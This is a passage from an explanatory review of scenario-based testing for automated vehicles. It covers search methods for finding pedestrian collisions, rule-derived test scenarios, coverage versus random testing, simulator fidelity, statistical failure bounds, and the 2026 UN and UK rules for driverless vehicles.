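Setting every parameter except braking to two decimal places gives about nine billion possible test cases. The score falls below zero when the car comes within five metres of the pedestrian and reaches −5 in a collision.

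The search found a collision when the car was travelling at 58.06 km/h and the pedestrian at 17.82 km/h, with an angle of 4.57° and braking of 3 m/s². With the other values almost unchanged, failures occurred at pedestrian speeds from 15.69 to 19.83 km/h. Presumably, slower pedestrians had not yet reached the car's path and faster ones had already crossed it. The paper lists four more failures, at car speeds from 42 to 60 km/h. In all five, the pedestrian was moving faster than 11 km/h, so a rule limiting pedestrians to walking pace would have excluded these failures.

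The search found no violations with braking above 5 m/s², but the researchers' conclusion that braking harder than this would be a safe strategy is too strong. They set the car's radar range to 15 metres, and a car braking at 6 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 23 metres to stop. At the higher speeds, the car cannot have avoided the pedestrian by stopping in time. The pedestrian must have been out of its path when it arrived, and a different starting position could change that.

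The collision has the same problem in reverse. Braking at 3 m/s², the car needs 43 metres to stop from 58 km/h. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) criticize searches for critical scenarios because these searches often create situations the vehicle cannot handle and then count the crash against it, which they call a false rejection. This crash would be a false rejection if the test were meant to judge the braking software. But the use case requires the car to slow down for a pedestrian it cannot yet detect, so the crash is a real failure. At 3 m/s², the car can stop within 15 metres only from about 34 km/h or less, so it was driving past the parked cars too fast.

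The paper does not compare the search with random draws, which might have done well. The failing pedestrian speeds cover more than a quarter of the range tested, at least near that collision. The researchers plot 22 runs with braking fixed at 3 m/s². If only a tenth of such test cases failed, 22 random draws would include a failure 90% of the time.

### Scenarios from traffic rules

Random draws and Bayesian optimization both need somebody to decide what kinds of situation to include. *Ontology-based Scenario Generation for Automated Driving Systems Verification and Validation* (Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues, 2024), which Jennings co-wrote, derives situations from the rules of the road. Its method uses an ontology, a structured description of the things that can appear in a scenario and how they relate.

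An engineer first rewrites a rule in formal logic, for example "if a pedestrian is in the car's lane and in front of it, the car must not drive forward". The method then swaps the two halves, so the input is "the car must not drive forward" and the output is a pedestrian in the lane ahead. Reasoning software works out the relationships and adds them to the scenario. The swapped rule works as an instruction for building a test of the original rule, although it is not true as a statement about driving, since a car may also have to stop for a red light.

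The researchers based the pedestrian crossing scenario on Article 21 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and Rule 195 of the UK Highway Code. The scenario has a two-lane urban road and a pedestrian 10 to 20 metres ahead of the car, at an angle of 85 to 95 degrees to it.

Overtaking is harder because each step has its own conditions. For a rule with *n* conditions, the method creates one scenario in which all of them hold and *n* more that each violate one. In one of these, the car behind has already started to overtake. In another, the overtaken car speeds up as the automated car moves back in. A random generator might eventually produce these scenarios, but the rule-based method includes them by design and specifies what the car should have done.

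The main drawback is the manual work. An engineer has to define terms such as "suitable gap" in the Highway Code before a computer can use them. The scenarios also contain ranges instead of exact values, and Bruto da Costa and colleagues suggest Bayesian optimization as one way to choose the values. The two methods could therefore work in sequence, although the paper tests neither that combination nor the scenarios' ability to find faults. The method also does not produce dangers that no rule mentions, such as a loose wheel on the road.

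### Does guidance beat chance?

Two experiments at the University of York used situation coverage, the share of defined situation types that a set of tests includes, and found little advantage over random testing. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) put seven deliberate faults into simple driving software. They sorted random road maps into 216 types using three distances, including the one from the car's start to its target. One generator ran a map only if its type was new, a filter borrowed from chip verification, while the other ran every map it generated. Both had the same computing time.

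| | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of map types tested | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Covering more than twice as many types made little difference because the faults were easy to find. The software was also so immature that about a third of runs had an accident even with no fault added. Guidance helped most with two faults that appeared only during overtaking, raising the share of runs that revealed them by 16 percentage points. Hawkins and Alexander expect guidance to be more useful for mature software with rarer faults.

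In the later T-junction experiment, Tahir and Alexander added three faults, one at a time, and counted the extra crashes in 100 runs. Random generation triggered the faults 39, 24 and 10 times, and coverage-guided generation 28, 21 and 7 times. Differences this small could be due to chance. But the guided runs gave more reliable failure rates for each type of encounter, because the random generator tested some types only a few times.

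These results provide little evidence about Bayesian optimization, because the York generators recorded which situations they had tried but did not use the outcomes to choose the next ones.

A more relevant comparison is *DreamTest* (2026), which tests AI agents trained by trial and error on a parking task, a small self-driving car called DonkeyCar and a simulated humanoid. It searches for failures using ten learned models that stand in for the simulator, then confirms them in the simulator. Out of 50 proposed tests, random testing found on average fewer than one new failure on either driving task, and at most four on the humanoid. The best searches using learned models did better. But MDPFuzz, an existing tool that does not use such models, did about as badly as random testing, and no search algorithm was best on every task. The count per 50 tests also leaves out the resources needed to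 train the ten models.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, tested two automated driving systems, including one in a scenario with a pedestrian crossing the road. Their search generates new test cases from the most dangerous earlier ones, and runs a test in a slow, detailed simulator only when a fast, simple one is likely to give a different verdict. It found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the same kind of search using the detailed simulator alone. The study had no purely random baseline, so it shows how to make guided search more efficient but not how much better guided search is than random search.

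Guided search is most useful where failures are rare and nearby test cases give some warning of them. Random draws, like representative road miles, are still useful for estimating how common failures are. For example, 3,000 independent draws with no failures would show with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the test cases fail.

Li and colleagues found that most of the eight open-source autopilots they tested could pass a critical test and then fail a less critical one, so passing the hardest tests is not a reason to skip the easier ones. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), which uses the same search technique as the WMG team, recommends testing everyday driving as well as high-risk cases, as the Swedish interviewees did.

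## Judging the results: simulator fidelity, coverage and remaining risk

Testers run most scenarios in a simulator. A pass there is evidence about the real car only if the simulated sensors, roads and brakes behave enough like real ones. If the simulated radar detects the pedestrian behind parked cars half a second earlier than a real one would, the car could stop in time in the simulator but hit the pedestrian on the road.

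### Certifying the simulator

Carmakers traditionally certified vehicle systems with certified tools, but simulators for automated vehicles had no such certification at the time of *Certifying a Synthetic Environment for CAV Validation and Verification* (2019). In that paper, Groenewald, Dhadyalla and colleagues, including Jennings, set out to find what a simulator would need to be certifiable.

They reviewed 67 standards and kept the 12 about features that control the vehicle, such as adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. From these they extracted test scenarios, with the permitted values and pass criteria. In one cruise control test, the car follows another vehicle travelling at 36 km/h, which then brakes gently to a stop. The road is flat and dry, and visibility is over a kilometre. The car passes if it stops behind the other vehicle. A simulator must be able to reproduce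 these conditions to replace the physical test.

This sets a low minimum, because the only moving objects in the 12 standards were a typical motorway vehicle, a motorcycle and an adult pedestrian. A simulator could meet the whole list without being able to show a running child. The standards also cover driver assistance and partial automation, because the researchers found a clear lack of standards for Level 4 and above.

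A simulator can stage a scenario without staging it accurately. Groenewald and colleagues left sensor fidelity to a second paper and put test coverage outside their scope. They point out that a simulator can feed in data at several places, from the scene in front of a real sensor to the processed signal behind it. The later the data enters, the more of the real sensor the test skips. They planned to check four software packages against fidelity requirements, and wrote that it would be "futile" to try to certify a simulator that could not meet those requirements.

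### Comparing simulation with the track

A Swedish project later ran the same five use cases in simulation and on a test track with a Volvo XC90. At the end of the project, Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad held a workshop with seven of the participants and surveyed ten for their paper *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions* (2025). The participants identified 17 difficulties. All ten respondents had struggled to match simulated sensors to physical ones and to move data between companies' proprietary formats.

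Sensors are hard to model partly for commercial reasons. Only the supplier knows a sensor well enough to model it accurately, and suppliers keep their sensors' weaknesses secret. The project therefore used ideal sensor models, which never distort a signal or miss an obstacle. In the hazard-based test of the pod, the classifier has to report the obstacle. An ideal model would undermine that test by giving the classifier better data than it gets on the road. Testers can add delays or faults to the model, but they have to know which ones the real sensor is prone to.

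Simulated and recorded data also have different time steps, so they have to be aligned. At 50 km/h, an alignment error of a tenth of a second shifts the car by 1.4 metres, which could look like a flaw in the simulator or hide a real one.

The project also had no agreed measure of what counted as a close enough match, although its members had spent years on this comparison. One respondent noted that the UN's proposed test framework left open how to derive the metrics and thresholds. The ten respondents all came from one project, so their answers cannot show how common these problems are across the industry.

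Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose one. Two of the five authors work at WMG. Their measure, Risk Estimation Fidelity, compares the failure rate in simulation with the rate on the road. The simulator qualifies if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen margin, with a chosen confidence. They illustrate it with invented numbers, counting near misses as failures and requiring 95% confidence that the rates are within two percentage points:

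| Runs | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that it is within 2 points of the road rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 on the road | 17 | 3.4% | – |
| 2,000 simulated | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| 4,000 simulated | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
| 2,000 in an improved simulator | 58 | 2.9% | over 95% |

Most of the uncertainty here comes from the 500 road runs, and more simulation cannot reduce it. In the example, the testers then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator, which narrows the estimate of the simulator's near-miss rate to between 2.69% and 2.98%. The road runs alone are compatible with a rate from about 1.8% to 5%.

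The measure works less well for crashes. If a car crashes once in a million encounters, 500 road runs will almost certainly include no crash, and a simulator that also produces none will appear to match perfectly. The simulator and the road can also have equal failure rates even though the failures are different. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They treat a failed comparison as good evidence that the simulator or the road sample is flawed, but before trusting a simulator that passes, they want evidence about its physical models and the quality of its development.

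### A common language for scenarios

Other people also need to be able to read a test, repeat it and compare the results. Zhang, Khastgir and Jennings addressed this in 2020 in *Scenario Description Language for Automated Driving Systems*. Simulators often use their own languages. A regulator also needs a description that a non-specialist can follow, while a test engineer needs one that a machine can run.

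Their language therefore has two levels. Level 1 is structured text, and Level 2 adds the detail that a simulator or test track needs. Both describe who does what, on what road and in what conditions. The example below uses illustrative values and a simplified layout:

| Part | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A car overtakes the automated car, moves into its lane and slows down | Lane change left with cut-in, from the front right; speed 25–30 m/s; braking 2–4 m/s² |
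| Road | A straight motorway | Motorway; 3 lanes; lane width 3.5–4.5 m; curvature 0° |
| Conditions | A dry, sunny morning | Rain 0 mm/h; wind below 5 m/s; sun 30° above the horizon |

Software turns the Level 2 description into test cases by picking a value from each range.

Each vehicle manoeuvre combines one of nine actions, such as changing lane, with one of four relations to another vehicle, such as cutting in, giving 36 combinations. An eight-point compass specifies the position, because a car can move into a lane ahead of another car or behind it. Describing movement relative to the automated car also makes the test more robust. If the other car cut in at a fixed time and place, an automated car that drove slightly slower than expected might never meet it, and would pass without having to respond to the cut-in.

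Zhang and colleagues ran the movement part of the language in CARLA, an open-source simulator. The road descriptions were harder to test because little software could build a road scene from them automatically.

They also converted a crash from STATS19, Britain's public record of road accidents, using 14 of its 67 variables. The record showed a vehicle overtaking on a dry motorway in daylight, but not how the crash happened. The researchers assumed that the overtaking vehicle cut in and slowed down, and that the other driver did not brake. This is a reasonable way to build a test, but anyone who reuses the scenario should know which parts are assumptions.

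WMG's shared library of such scenarios is Safety Pool, a database it set up with the American company Deepen AI. A shared library lets a regulator run the same scenario on cars from different companies. But developers can tune their software to scenarios they have seen, so a regulator would need to vary the values or withhold some scenarios.

The size of a library is a poor measure of its coverage. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 330 scenarios generated automatically by DoppelTest. Of these, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes that should not have affected the car's driving.

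### From passes to a failure rate

Even with a varied scenario library and an accurate simulator, a tester still needs a way to decide when to stop and to estimate how much risk remains after the car passes its last test. Zhao and colleagues argue that scenario-based testing currently provides neither. A coverage score does not measure how often the car will fail, and it can fall without any change to the car if the situations are divided more finely.

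Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of those faults could prevent fewer failures than fixing a single fault that causes one every five years.

Their remedy is to estimate the probability of failure per scenario, meaning the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in use. Testers can build it up from categories:

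probability of failure = (share of category 1 × failure rate in category 1) + (share of category 2 × failure rate in category 2) + …

This also provides a stopping rule. Testers continue until the estimate is low enough, with enough confidence, for whoever accepts the risk. They can still concentrate on hard cases and correct for the imbalance afterwards, a method called importance sampling. If running children are 50 times as common in the tests as on the road, each failure involving one counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The unsolved problems listed by Zhao and colleagues include estimating how common each situation is on the road, which changes with new roads and roadworks.

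Suppose a car passes all 1,000 simulated encounters with a pedestrian stepping out from behind parked cars. As with crash-free miles, dividing 3 by 1,000 gives a failure rate of at most about 3 in 1,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. If the situation arises once every 100 miles, the car will meet it 1,000 times in 100,000 miles, so at that rate it could still fail about 3 times over that distance.

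The bound is 39 times higher than the human rate that RAND used, which was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.077 per 100,000 miles. It is also 8 times higher than Waymo's human benchmark for crashes with any injury. The car may be far safer than the bound, but 1,000 passes cannot show that.

Lowering the bound to RAND's rate would take about 39,000 passes, and this one situation could then cause as many injuries as human drivers cause in all situations together. Limiting it to 1% of the human rate would take 3.9 million passes. At a minute and a half per run, as in the T-junction experiment, 100 computers could finish in about six weeks. Simulation makes such numbers feasible because it leaves out the uneventful miles between encounters. But the calculation rests on several assumptions:

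- **The runs are independent and representative.** Grouping them 20 to a scenario, as in WMG's 3,000-run study, could leave the tester with only 50 independent passes and a bound of about 6%. The bound does not apply at all to runs that a search algorithm has picked.
- **The simulator gives the result that the road would.** If it wrongly shows a pass in one encounter out of 1,000, millions more runs will not reveal the error.
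- **The software stays the same** during the tests and afterwards.
- **The frequency is right.** If the situation arises every 10 miles, the number of failures allowed is ten times higher.
- **Every failure injures someone.** Many would be near misses or light contacts, so the comparison with human injury rates is harsh on the car.

Zhao and colleagues also show mathematically that neither scenario-based nor mile-based testing is always better at removing faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester has 1,000 runs and 100 scenario categories, and that one category has a fault that causes failure in 1% of its cases. The tester can give each category 10 runs or draw all 1,000 in the proportions found on the road.

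| Faulty category's share of real driving | Chance of finding the fault with 10 runs per category | Chance of finding it with runs drawn as on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% |

Equal allocation is better for the rare category, but a fault there causes only 1/200 as many failures. The rare category may still deserve the effort if its failures are much more severe.

Testing alone is not enough to establish very low failure rates, so Zhao and colleagues suggest adding prior knowledge through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor might be able to justify only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million. The method covers every probability distribution that fits this belief and gives the least favourable result after the tests. How to justify such beliefs for automated vehicles remains an open problem.

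### When a pass proves little

Li and colleagues raise a different objection, that a car can pass a test without doing anything right, which they call false acceptance. In their example, a car merges onto a main road while another vehicle approaches the merge point at the same speed. If the danger zone extends five metres either side of that point, the two can collide only when their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. In every other run, a car that ignores the other vehicle passes. Li and colleagues would therefore use only tests in which the car must change its speed to pass.

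Representative sampling, by contrast, includes easy encounters because they are part of what a car meets on the road. Both approaches are sound, provided the tester counts passes and road encounters in the same way. Suppose that in 900 of the 1,000 pedestrian encounters, the car would have missed the pedestrian without reacting. Only the other 100 passes tested the car's reaction, so the bound for those encounters is 3%. The earlier bound of 3 failures per 100,000 miles still holds if "every 100 miles" refers to all encounters, but it rises to 30 if the phrase refers only to encounters in which the car has to react.

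Testers also need to check who caused each failure. Li and colleagues cite an analysis in which other vehicles were responsible for 151 of the 192 accidents that a tool called AV-Fuzzer produced.

Current autopilots can also be inconsistent. In earlier tests, some passed a scenario and then failed it after the testers rotated the layout on the map without changing any distance or speed. Li and colleagues placed an approaching vehicle 35 metres from a merge, and an AI autopilot called LMDrive merged ahead of it. When they added a second vehicle behind the first, LMDrive waited for both, although the second should have made no difference. Such inconsistency weakens any method, including Bayesian optimization, that infers the result of one test from similar ones.

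Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible with the current state of the art, and want developers to design autopilots that behave consistently. They tested eight open autopilots, so the failure rates they found do not apply to the driverless taxis now in service.

### What regulators accept in late 2026

The international standard ISO 34505:2025 covers how to evaluate test scenarios and turn them into test cases. It helps different testers work in the same way, but following a common procedure does not determine how much risk is acceptable.

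On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible, and monitor their vehicles in service, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no "unreasonable risk". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence must combine virtual, track and real-world testing in a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, calls this a "safety assurance" approach, in contrast to a single pass mark.

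The rules consist of two instruments. One is a regulation for approving cars, buses, goods vehicles and quadricycles, numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country puts into effect through its own law. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gave January 2027. The dates may differ because the two instruments follow different procedures. Officials were still drafting guidance on what evidence to accept, and a version was due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

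WMG's part in writing standards is clearer than its influence on the UN rules. Khastgir led the project for ISO 34503, which defines the terms for an operational design domain, and Zhang and colleagues used its categories in their scenario language. The evidence for WMG's influence on the UN rules is Khastgir's own comment in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) that scientific evidence, "including research carried out at WMG", supported decisions on the content. He did not name the research or the decisions. The rules' demand for credible virtual tests fits what Groenewald and colleagues argued in 2019, but that does not show that their paper led to it.

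Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a Statement of Safety Principles, with the aim that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average crash rates used by RAND and Waymo, which include drunk and distracted drivers. It is also harder to quantify, because crash statistics do not separate careful and competent drivers from the rest.

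The statement was still a draft in September 2026, when the transport technology association ITS UK, in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), supported it as a foundation for regulation. The statement's principles describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. Testers can turn these into scenarios and pass criteria, but the principles do not define how many passes are enough.

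The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers congestion, accessibility, passenger safeguarding and dealings with the emergency services, as well as crash risk, as criteria for consent to passenger services. After MPs debated automated vehicle safety in November, the motor industry body IMI called for mandatory competence requirements for technicians who work on driverless vehicles (Salisbury, 2026, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*). Maintenance affects the value of test results because a car that passed with correctly aligned sensors may not perform the same way after a poor repair.
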